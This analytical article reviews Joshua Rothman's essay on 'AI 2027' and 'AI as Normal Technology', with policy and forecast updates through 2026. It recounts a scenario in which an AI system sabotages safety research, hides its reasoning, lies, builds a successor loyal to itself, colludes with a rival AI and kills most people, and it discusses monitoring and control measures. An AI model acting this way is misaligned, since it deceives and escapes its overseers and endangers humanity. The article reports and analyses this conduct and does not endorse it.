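# Joshua Rothman's New Yorker essay "Two Paths for A.I."

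## The essay and the debate it entered

*The New Yorker* published Joshua Rothman's essay on the future of artificial intelligence, *Two Paths for A.I.*, online on 27 May 2025. It appeared in his column, "Open Questions", under a line presenting our choice as remaining passive or asserting control. Rothman was responding to two long forecasts from the previous month. In one, AI systems learn to improve themselves and escape human control within a few years. In the other, AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people keep control of it throughout. Rothman read both, interviewed their authors, tried to work out how knowledgeable people could disagree so completely, and then offered his own view, which he thought the rest of society could act on.

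Rothman is a general essayist who has had to study AI to write about it. In 2023 he profiled Geoffrey Hinton, the British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems. According to Nieman Storyboard, a site about the craft of journalism, he prepared by reading histories of AI, working through a textbook on deep learning and taking an online course in linear algebra. In August 2024 he published *In the Age of A.I., What Makes People Unique?*, a column on what is still worth valuing in human beings. In April 2025 he asked in another essay whether we are taking AI seriously enough, and urged people outside the industry to help shape it. He discussed the same theme on the magazine's radio programme, in an episode that WNYC Studios released as *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*. "Two Paths for A.I." is also written for people who will live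 with the technology but do not build it.

### The authors and their terms

The essay opens with a phone call between Rothman and Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Kokotajlo quit in the spring of 2024 because he thought the company was unprepared for what it was building. When he left, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though this put his equity at risk. A mutual friend put him in touch with Rothman, who found him "affable, informed, and anxious". Kokotajlo had come to AI from graduate study in philosophy, and part of his job at OpenAI had been to forecast when AI would reach various levels of ability. He worried most about alignment, which means making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. He told Rothman that progress on alignment was lagging behind progress in intelligence.

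Kokotajlo now leads a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027" on 3 April 2025. He wrote it with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety research and policy; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. "AI 2027" is a scenario told month by month and driven by recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. If each turn of the loop takes less time than the one before, ability could rise very quickly, which writers on AI call an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People outside the field soon read it too. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo and introduced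 him as "herald of the apocalypse". Douthat admitted that his first reading had left him with about two hours of dark thoughts.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton, where Narayanan is a professor and Kapoor was a doctoral student when they wrote their paper. They were already known for *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book in which they argued that sellers of AI often exaggerate what it can do and sometimes lie about it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their "AI as Normal Technology" on 15 April 2025. They call AI "normal" to make a claim about its pace and safety, while accepting that it may turn out to matter as much as electricity or the internet.

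The claim about pace rests on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, including the necessary changes in habits, organisations and rules. A laboratory can build an X-ray-reading model in a year, but a hospital then has to buy it, insure it, fit it into the working day and decide who answers for its mistakes. A more capable model does not speed up those steps. The claim about safety rests on control, which here means limits, monitoring and human oversight that keep an AI system safe even if it is not aligned. Someone who relies on control does not need to be sure that a system has good aims. It may be enough that the system cannot reach the bank account, that a person reviews its work, and that someone can switch it off. Kokotajlo fears that such measures stop working against a system much smarter than its overseers, so for him nearly everything depends on alignment.

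The two texts came out twelve days apart by coincidence, and neither is a reply to the other. Journalists and readers, Rothman prominently among them, set the texts against each other. He read them back to back, then spoke to the authors one after another in a single afternoon. He wrote that it was like discussing spirituality with Richard Dawkins and the Pope.

Pairing "AI 2027" with "AI as Normal Technology" makes for a good essay, but the two paths in its title leave out two others. How fast AI will change the world and whether people can stay in charge of it are separate questions, so the answers can combine in four ways. "AI 2027" describes change that is fast and dangerous, while "AI as Normal Technology" describes change that is slow and manageable. Many people in the industry expect it to be fast and manageable. Others worry that it will be slow and dangerous, with people gradually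 handing over decisions to AI and never getting round to taking them back.

### Why the experts disagree

Rothman starts his explanation with the parable of the blind men and the elephant, each of whom takes the part he has touched for the whole animal. AI is new, and nobody has seen all of it. But he doesn't think partial knowledge accounts for so wide a gap, and he quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about "deep differences in worldviews" among people who debate AI safety. In his sketch of those differences, West Coast thinkers are drawn to visions of rapid transformation, while East Coast academics recoil from them. AI researchers trust quick experiments, while other computer scientists want theory and rigour. People inside the industry hope to make history, and people outside it are tired of hype. He thinks these differences rest on rarely stated views about what people want, how societies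 change, how technology develops and what thinking is.

This description is recognisable. Kokotajlo came from a San Francisco company, Narayanan and Kapoor work in New Jersey, and each side's manner fits its location. But there are exceptions. Dean was studying at Harvard when he helped write "AI 2027", and Kapoor had worked at Facebook before he went to Princeton. Hinton, whom Rothman had profiled at length, is among the most alarmed people in the field, yet he spent most of his career in universities, chiefly in Toronto. The wish to make history doesn't fit Kokotajlo well either, since he quit the company where he might have made it.

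Even if people's views on AI matched their coast and profession perfectly, it would be unclear which caused which. Someone who expects AI to remake the world within the decade has a strong reason to move to San Francisco and join a laboratory, and someone who doubts it has a strong reason to stay in a university, so people's views may determine where they live and work. Or their surroundings may shape their views. Laboratory staff have evidence from seeing new models before anyone else does, but they also face pressure from spending their days among colleagues whose fortunes depend on the models being important. Rothman does not choose between these accounts. Until someone does, a reader can learn from the map of coasts and professions who holds which view, but very little about why and nothing about who is right. The map may also do some harm by encouraging each side to dismiss the other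 as a product of its surroundings.

The contrast between the coasts also misrepresents the policy debate, because it puts Kokotajlo on the same side as the technology companies. He shares their belief in rapid progress, but in the summer of 2025 he was warning that they could not be trusted to manage it, while some of the largest were lobbying to stop states from regulating AI.

Rothman gives the list of unspoken views only part of one sentence, but it is the better part of the explanation. Someone who thinks research is mostly thinking, for example, will expect a million tireless artificial researchers to transform a science in months. Someone who thinks it is mostly waiting for experiments to finish, for money and for other people's permission will expect those researchers to have to wait too. Both can read the same benchmark results and make forecasts decades apart. Unlike a postal address,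 such beliefs can be argued about and, to some extent, tested.

### The cost of disagreement

Rothman moves on because the quarrel's effect on everyone else troubles him. He observes that arguing about AI is unusually interesting, and that this interest may be a trap. When "AI 2027" appeared, many insiders accepted its premises and disputed its dates. He remarks that if an asteroid were on its way, nobody would want NASA to debate whether it would land before or after lunch. Meanwhile, those who think about doomsday found the sensible measures in the Princeton paper, such as keeping people in the loop on important tasks, too dull to discuss.

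Rothman's central claim in the first half of the essay is that a technology that shapes society needs a consensus on which non-specialists can act. Experts who make a joint recommendation are hard to ignore, but when they split into rival camps, decision-makers can dismiss both and do nothing, which in his view was the current plan. He then goes through each forecast in turn and closes with a shared picture of people who stay accountable for what machines do, as in a well-run factory.

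Rothman's example of the harm was a clause in the federal budget bill that the House of Representatives had passed on 22 May, five days before the essay appeared. It would have barred states from regulating AI models and automated decision systems for ten years, until 2035, eight years after the year in Kokotajlo's title. Rothman joked that by the time we could regulate AI, it might be regulating us. The clause looks little better on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they count regulation among the ordinary constraints that keep AI's spread slow and safe, and the ban would have weakened that constraint.

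The Senate voted 99–1 to strike the clause on 1 July 2025, and President Trump signed the bill without it three days later, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Efforts at pre-emption, the lawyers' term for displacing state law with federal law, have continued. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A White House framework followed in March 2026 and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted on 29 November. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a September Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI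 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June House draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for a still more limited form, "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand.

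The clause is an awkward example for the claim that divided experts let decision-makers do nothing. Its backers wanted something definite and came close to getting it, despite the conflicting advice. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named Microsoft and Meta among the companies that had made the pause their top priority, and two White House technology advisers supported it. According to Axios (2025), ordinary political objections defeated it. Some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI rules, and some disliked the threat to popular internet grants. Senators had by then softened the measure until it only kept states that regulate AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Even so, only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, which means the Senate was nearly unanimous on a question about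 AI while the experts agreed on very little.

The states have not waited for a consensus either. Six months after Trump warned them against regulating AI, they were increasingly passing their own rules, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). Agreement among experts does not guarantee action anyway. Climate scientists have agreed about the cause of global warming for decades, but governments have moved slowly.

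Rothman's claim is more plausible in a weaker form, that disagreement among experts makes it easier for Congress not to act. In a letter dated 19 November 2026, John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, complained that the Senate "is acting too slowly" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked the next majority leader to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, the process central to "AI 2027". Chris Van Hollen, a candidate for that post, replied with a plan for binding safety rules and wrote that "we cannot be paralyzed by the scale of the task at hand" (quoted in Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026). Neither senator blamed disagreement among experts. Hickenlooper wrote of "AI experts" who warn of a catastrophe in the short term, as though the experts all agreed, but that description hardly fits Narayanan and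 Kapoor. Politicians seldom admit that conflicting advice gave them an excuse, so the senators' silence is weak evidence against Rothman. It does suggest that a legislator who wants to act can simply choose which experts to follow.

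## How the essay presents "AI 2027"

Rothman's account of "AI 2027" centers on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a smarter one. He describes the systems passing tasks and messages among themselves until they resemble a company inside the company that made them. Eventually new systems arrive too quickly for the human programmers to study them and decide whether anyone can control them.

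This is a fair summary, but it leaves out most of the numbers, which matter because an intelligence explosion is a claim about speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a fictional company called OpenBrain, which trains its models, Agent-1 and its successors, to be good above all at AI research, hoping to outrun its American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent. *AI 2027* measures the resulting speedup as a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain does as much research in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms. The other half of AI progress comes from adding computing power, which grows at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

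These are the main stages in the text as first published, which Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, copied there with Kokotajlo's permission:

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | State of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 codes well but needs careful management |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best engineers at running experiments |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 outdoes the best human coders, with 200,000 copies at work |
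| June 2027 | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully |
| August 2027 | 25 | AI outdoes people at every part of AI research |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 makes a year's algorithmic progress every week |

By December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence.

"AI 2027" bases these figures on research speeding up by much less than the workforce grows. In March, the copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirty times, but research goes only four times faster because it also needs good judgement about what to try and enough chips to try it on. "AI 2027" estimates that people without AI's help would need about three and a half years to get from an AI that outdoes every coder to one that outdoes every AI researcher. It then applies a multiplier that climbs from 5 to 25 along the way, which shortens the step to about four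 months. Both inputs are guesses. "AI 2027" says the climb that fills the year 2027 in its story could plausibly go five times slower or five times faster, so it might take anything from ten weeks to five years.

Rothman's point about lost time also appears in "AI 2027." By April 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. But OpenBrain does catch Agent-4, the system that betrays it. In September, tests show that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal workings also detect a good deal of activity about deception and takeover. In the version on the AI Futures Project's site, the safety team then asks the company to shelve Agent-4, and someone leaks the team's memo to *The New York Times*. In October, a committee of company executives and government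 officials has to decide what to do.

### The two endings

The story splits at the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to people. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the American government and strikes a secret deal with its counterpart AI in China. In mid-2030, Consensus-1, the system they create together, kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

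In the AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of models called Safer, which reason in English that people can read. The first speeds research up 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so the company gives up speed for safety. The second is aligned by January 2028. The United States and China agree to a treaty that July, and people live on in great comfort under a small Oversight Committee that controls the AI.

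Rothman described a scenario in which superintelligent systems "dominate or exterminate" humanity by 2030. That fits the race ending, where the machines take control and later kill everyone, but not the slowdown ending, where the American AI obeys people and the danger is that so few people give the orders. Rodriguez and Cox describe the outcomes more accurately, as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rothman's emphasis does match what the authors behind "AI 2027" thought likely. They wrote the race ending first, as the course that seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for a way humans might stay in control from the same starting point. They also warned readers not to take the slowdown ending as a recommendation.

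Rothman's description of the scenario as "almost entirely" about militarisation is less accurate. Most of the chapters set in 2027 deal with how OpenBrain trains its models, whether they are honest, who is losing their job and what voters think. The scenario does include plenty of militarisation. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, Washington retaliates with cyberattacks, the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres, and by 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones carrying poison. But even during the arms build-up in the race ending, the new factories use most of their capacity to build more factories. The rivalry with China matters mainly because it gives everyone a reason not to stop, with DeepCent only two months behind when the committee votes.

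Rothman also gets a location wrong. He writes that China responds to the breakthroughs of June 2027 by building a "Centralized Development Zone" in Taiwan. In "AI 2027", China builds the zone a year earlier, in mid-2026, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant on the mainland. He probably confused the two names. The mistake changes the story because China could hardly build a data centre in Taiwan without first taking the island. In mid-2026 some Chinese officials are only talking about a blockade or an invasion, and in August 2027 more than 80 per cent of American AI chips still come from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

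### A story about decisions

Rothman reads "AI 2027" as fundamentally a story about bad decisions by people in AI companies. The plot supports his reading, since only two committee members have to change their minds to turn one ending into the other. By the time the committee votes, OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, although the company can't verify the system's aims. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain's leaders accept quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. When China offers large concessions in return for a pause, they ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he agrees with them.

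As that exchange suggests, the companies do not act alone. Government officials sit on the committee, and the President could have accepted the Chinese offer. The danger also comes from a flaw in OpenBrain's training that nobody chose. The training rewards Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for appearing honest, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions it can't distinguish appearing honest from being honest. A wise vote in October 2027 saves humanity only because researchers then manage to correct this flaw within about three months. If the correction had taken ten years, the committee would have had to hold off its rivals for that long, and one wise vote would not have been enough. Rothman's reading explains why the endings differ, but not why the choice was so dangerous.

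### How much to believe a scenario

Rothman thinks "AI 2027" tells its story so confidently that a reader can forget how many uncertain things have to happen one after another. But he also thinks the story form makes people take seriously a possibility they might otherwise dismiss.

The team behind "AI 2027" knows about the first problem. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that a vague statement is more likely to come true, but a specific one gives people something to examine. The team wanted to write the most plausible detailed story it could, knowing that any particular detail might well be wrong.

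A small calculation shows how fast likelihood drains away. The numbers are purely illustrative and are not the authors' estimates. Suppose the disaster needs five things to happen:

1. AI learns to do AI research.
2. Research then becomes much faster.
3. The resulting systems have aims of their own.
4. The people in charge fail to stop them.
5. The systems are strong enough to take over.

If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. Each step looks likely, but the story as a whole will probably not come true. With ten such steps, the chance would be about 11 per cent.

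That is a good reason to distrust a gripping story, but the same calculation can also make a story seem less likely than it is. The 80 per cent for each step has to be its chance given that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who judges each step separately and then multiplies will often get too low a figure, because the steps are correlated. An AI that can transform research is also more likely to be able to outwit the people watching it. In the extreme case, where either all five steps happen or none do, the chance of the whole chain stays at 80 per cent.

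The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. If there were three independent routes, each with a 33 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them led there would be about 70 per cent. The scenario contains a smaller example of this. In March 2027 OpenBrain's models start to reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read, which helps Agent-4 hide its intentions. "AI 2027" adds that models might instead think in an efficient artificial language, or learn to pass messages in innocent-looking English, with much the same result. But it also allows that models might go on reasoning in plain and mostly truthful English, and says the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". Multiplying along the chain therefore gives a rough probability for this story, but the probability of the disaster also depends on all the other stories that could end in it,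 and nobody can list those.

There is some evidence for Rothman's second judgment. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario reached millions of readers, including Vice-President JD Vance. Few forecasts presented as probability curves reach that audience. "AI 2027" also gives a reason besides publicity for writing stories. It compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go and calls it impossible, but says that working through the whole sequence brought out questions its writers would otherwise have missed. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the parts of companies and governments, and threw away a complete first draft. But people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely, so a scenario can make readers take a possibility more seriously than it deserves.

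### The authors' dates

The title "AI 2027" suggests more certainty about that year than the authors had. A forecaster's median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' mode for AGI, meaning AI as capable as people at practically all intellectual work, but their medians were later. For strong AGI, meaning AI that does virtually everything top humans can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. All three therefore thought it would probably arrive later than it does in the story. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to clarify this. By then their medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

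In 2026 the forecast dates moved back towards the present. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reported new medians for the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His own median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work also moved about a year and a half closer. Coding agents had improved faster than either of them expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

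The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. In the scenario it arrives in August 2027. Strong AGI is a different milestone, so the new forecast is not exactly comparable with the older medians, but the authors again expect something close to the story they published. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast that moves out by years and most of the way back within twelve months still needs wide margins of error.

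Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, also assessed its accuracy in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. They calculated that, at that rate, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

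Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65 per cent came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and the building of data centres. On how much AI was speeding up work, the measure most central to the scenario, reality had reached only 17 per cent of the prediction by the authors' own estimate. One of them answered that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. The objection was a good one in February, because revenue can grow without any self-improvement. By November the speed-up had become the authors' strongest evidence. METR, which tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any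 figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and at 1.3 AI would be adding only about a quarter to the speed of progress.

### Automated research at the end of 2026

Rothman called recursive self-improvement "largely hypothetical", which was true in May 2025, when AI helped researchers write code but people did the research. Eighteen months later, AI seems to be speeding up its own development. Coding agents, which carry out software work with little supervision, have spread quickly. Kokotajlo noted in April that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, AI has increased the pace of progress there by well over half.

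AI could produce a speed-up of that size by writing code and running experiments while people still choose every research question. The remaining human work limits the overall speed. If AI did half of all research instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go twice as fast, and further improvements in AI's half would not make it any faster. This is why the multiplier in "AI 2027" rises steeply only after AI takes over the choice of experiments as well as the coding.

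METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a person would need, that the model can complete at a set rate of success. The scenario's forecast starts from a horizon of 30 minutes. A superhuman coder needs one of a little over a year, or around 2,000 working hours, with success on 80 per cent of tasks. Getting there takes about twelve doublings, which would take four years at a steady four months each. But in the forecast, each doubling is assumed to be 15 per cent easier than the one before. If each also takes 15 per cent less time, all twelve take just under two years. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up. In April 2026 Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at four months and Lifland put it at four and a half, roughly the pace at which the forecast began. Both have also come to doubt the measure itself.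 Halstead, Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear which time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

Informed people draw very different conclusions from this evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report in the week after the authors' update. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also gave doubters their own section.

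Current figures don't show whether the loop would keep itself going, which is the main uncertainty. Faster research produces better AI, but the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. If AI doubles the speed of research and the next discovery takes twice as much work, progress continues at its old rate. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, which limits how much work can go on at once. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's collection of forecasting research, *The future of AI*, explains how such limits could delay a runaway loop even after AI has taken over all AI research. "AI 2027" makes a large allowance for delays of this kind. In its scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, thinking at 50 times human speed, make research only 50 times faster. Nobody can yet measure whether that allowance is large enough, because people still do part of the work at every AI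 company.

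## How the essay presents "AI as Normal Technology"

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rests on the claim that the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor mean their argument to hold even if AI companies automate their own research, and write that it "is applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Rothman's summary loses this. He has them saying that superintelligence would take decades to invent, and among the obstacles he stresses the cost of hardware and the scarcity of training data. In fact, they give no date for its invention, because they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. The two camps do disagree about how fast AI will improve, but a reader of Rothman's summary would conclude that this is their main disagreement.

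"AI as Normal Technology" predicts slow effects, not slow invention. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that slow timelines follow "not because capabilities will hit a wall". The acceleration of AI research in 2026 would count heavily against a forecast of slow invention, but the evidence that matters most for a forecast of slow effects is how much people use AI in their work and what difference it makes. A critic could fairly complain that relying on such evidence makes the thesis hard to refute, since statistics on adoption and productivity arrive late and economists argue over them for years.

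### Four stages

In a slide talk that shares the paper's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. The last two make up diffusion.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowding around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and the last stretch of work needed to make a model useful | Studies of how much the product helps |
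| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives an example from law. Building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion.

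Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, and that tests tend to cover the parts of a job that are easiest to measure. A product can also do well in tests and then fail in use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

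Then people have to use the product for something that matters. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since, so these figures are now more useful as an example of the gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it at work than as a current measure of it.

Adaptation is usually the slowest stage. Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the flow of work and retrain the workers. That took decades, and better motors would not have sped it up much.

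The stages also feed back into one another, because people discover a product's faults by using it and developers need to know those faults to build the next version. Rothman's point about training data has some basis in Narayanan's slides, where he writes that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the paper on the blog Second Thoughts, mentions trade secrets and the unwritten knowledge of how a particular workplace does things as examples of the missing data. To get that data, a company has to put AI into workplaces instead of buying more text, and that takes time. The slides don't list hardware costs among the speed limits.

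### The vaccine

In the essay, Kapoor gives the example of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, which he correctly says took very little time to design and most of a year to reach the public.

| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the genome of the virus | 11 January 2020 | – |
| Moderna and American government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
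| The first volunteer receives a dose | 16 March 2020 | 63 |
| The US Food and Drug Administration grants emergency authorisation | 18 December 2020 | 277 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. Most of the time went on trials. The last and largest had about 30,000 volunteers, half of them on a placebo, and the researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught Covid in ordinary life to compare the two groups.

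This illustrates a bottleneck well, but it assumes that AI helps only with design. AI might also help choose trial sites where infections are about to rise, find volunteers or prepare the papers for the regulator. If it had halved the time between the first dose and authorisation, it would have saved about 139 days, or 40 per cent of the total. The calculation also leaves out the years scientists had already spent studying messenger RNA and the spike proteins of related coronaviruses, which allowed Moderna to settle a design in two days. AI might have shortened those years considerably.

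The trials themselves were unusually quick. The mumps vaccine, which held the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s. In 2020 companies overlapped stages of testing they would normally run one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked. So some of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits can be raised a lot when people badly want to raise them. Others can't, such as the time researchers had to wait for some of the volunteers to be exposed to Covid before they could tell whether the vaccine prevented it.

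Some fields have no such step. A mathematician can check a proof without recruiting volunteers, and a programmer can often test code in seconds. AI research is in between, since it needs experiments but runs them on computers. That is why "AI 2027" begins its intelligence explosion in AI research rather than medicine. The vaccine example is therefore much better evidence about how soon AI could cure diseases than about how soon it could improve itself.

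### The driverless car

The essay also uses driverless cars to show how slow the loop between use and improvement can be. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving software improved in a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more places and so collect the data for further improvement. But this driving happened on real roads, where a mistake could kill someone, and the process took more than two decades.

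Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has grown quickly since Rothman wrote. In early 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week across ten markets, twice as many rides as in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In February the company announced a $16 billion investment round, and one of the investors spoke of expansion to 20 more cities (Waymo, 2026). Waymo separately announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles of territory across five cities, including Nashville and Orlando (Waymo, 2026).

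If rides kept doubling every eleven months, they would grow from half a million a week to a hundred million in about seven years, which would still be a small share of all the trips Americans make. The history so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of development well, because a working product took decades. It gives less support to the idea that adoption must then be slow too. Once the cars worked, passengers needed little persuading, and the main limits were building cars and expanding to new cities.

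Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the long wait for driverless cars reflects a weakness of past AI. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If future systems learn at least as much from each hour of experience as people do, development will take much less time. This is a serious objection to using driverless cars as a guide to future AI, because *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't establish how much experience a machine must need.

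But faster learning would not remove the need to prove that a driverless car is safe. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95 per cent confident that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a car with the human rate would get that far without one only about 5 per cent of the time. The company would need that many miles however quickly the car learned to drive. Teenagers don't have to meet this standard before they drive, and a regulator could accept weaker evidence, such as the rate of minor crashes, so the length of testing depends partly on how much risk people will accept from a machine.

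### Intelligence and power

Slow diffusion would give people time to deal with dangerous AI, but it wouldn't make the AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about safety on the difference between intelligence and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can cross oceans in hours and dam rivers because they have inherited tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, a clever AI is not powerful until someone connects it to a bank account, a factory or an army. People also become more capable by using AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in comparing an AI with an unaided person.

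"AI as Normal Technology" also expresses doubt that extra intelligence would always bring much advantage. More calculation keeps producing better moves in chess, but an election depends on so many accidents that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. The paper suggests that trained people are already close to the limit, and predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than them at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. *Lab vs. Life* objects that a system no wiser than a good human expert could still have a large effect if it worked many times faster and in a million copies.

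Kokotajlo's group also rejects the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. It argues that size is hard to define too, since it can mean height, weight or volume, but everybody agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't address the point about power, because a very intelligent system might still lack the means to act.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether people would keep withholding the means to power from AI systems. Intelligence can help a system gain power by making it so useful that people want to give it more to do. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be more careful, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, and they want regulation to reinforce that caution. Their forecast that AI will be safe therefore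 depends on choices people haven't made yet.

### Familiar safety engineering

Most of the safety measures in the paper come from ordinary engineering. Companies can test a system before they use it, monitor it in operation, and fit the equivalent of a circuit breaker that cuts it off when it exceeds set limits. They can also limit its access to what its task requires and use simpler, more trusted AI systems to monitor more capable ones.

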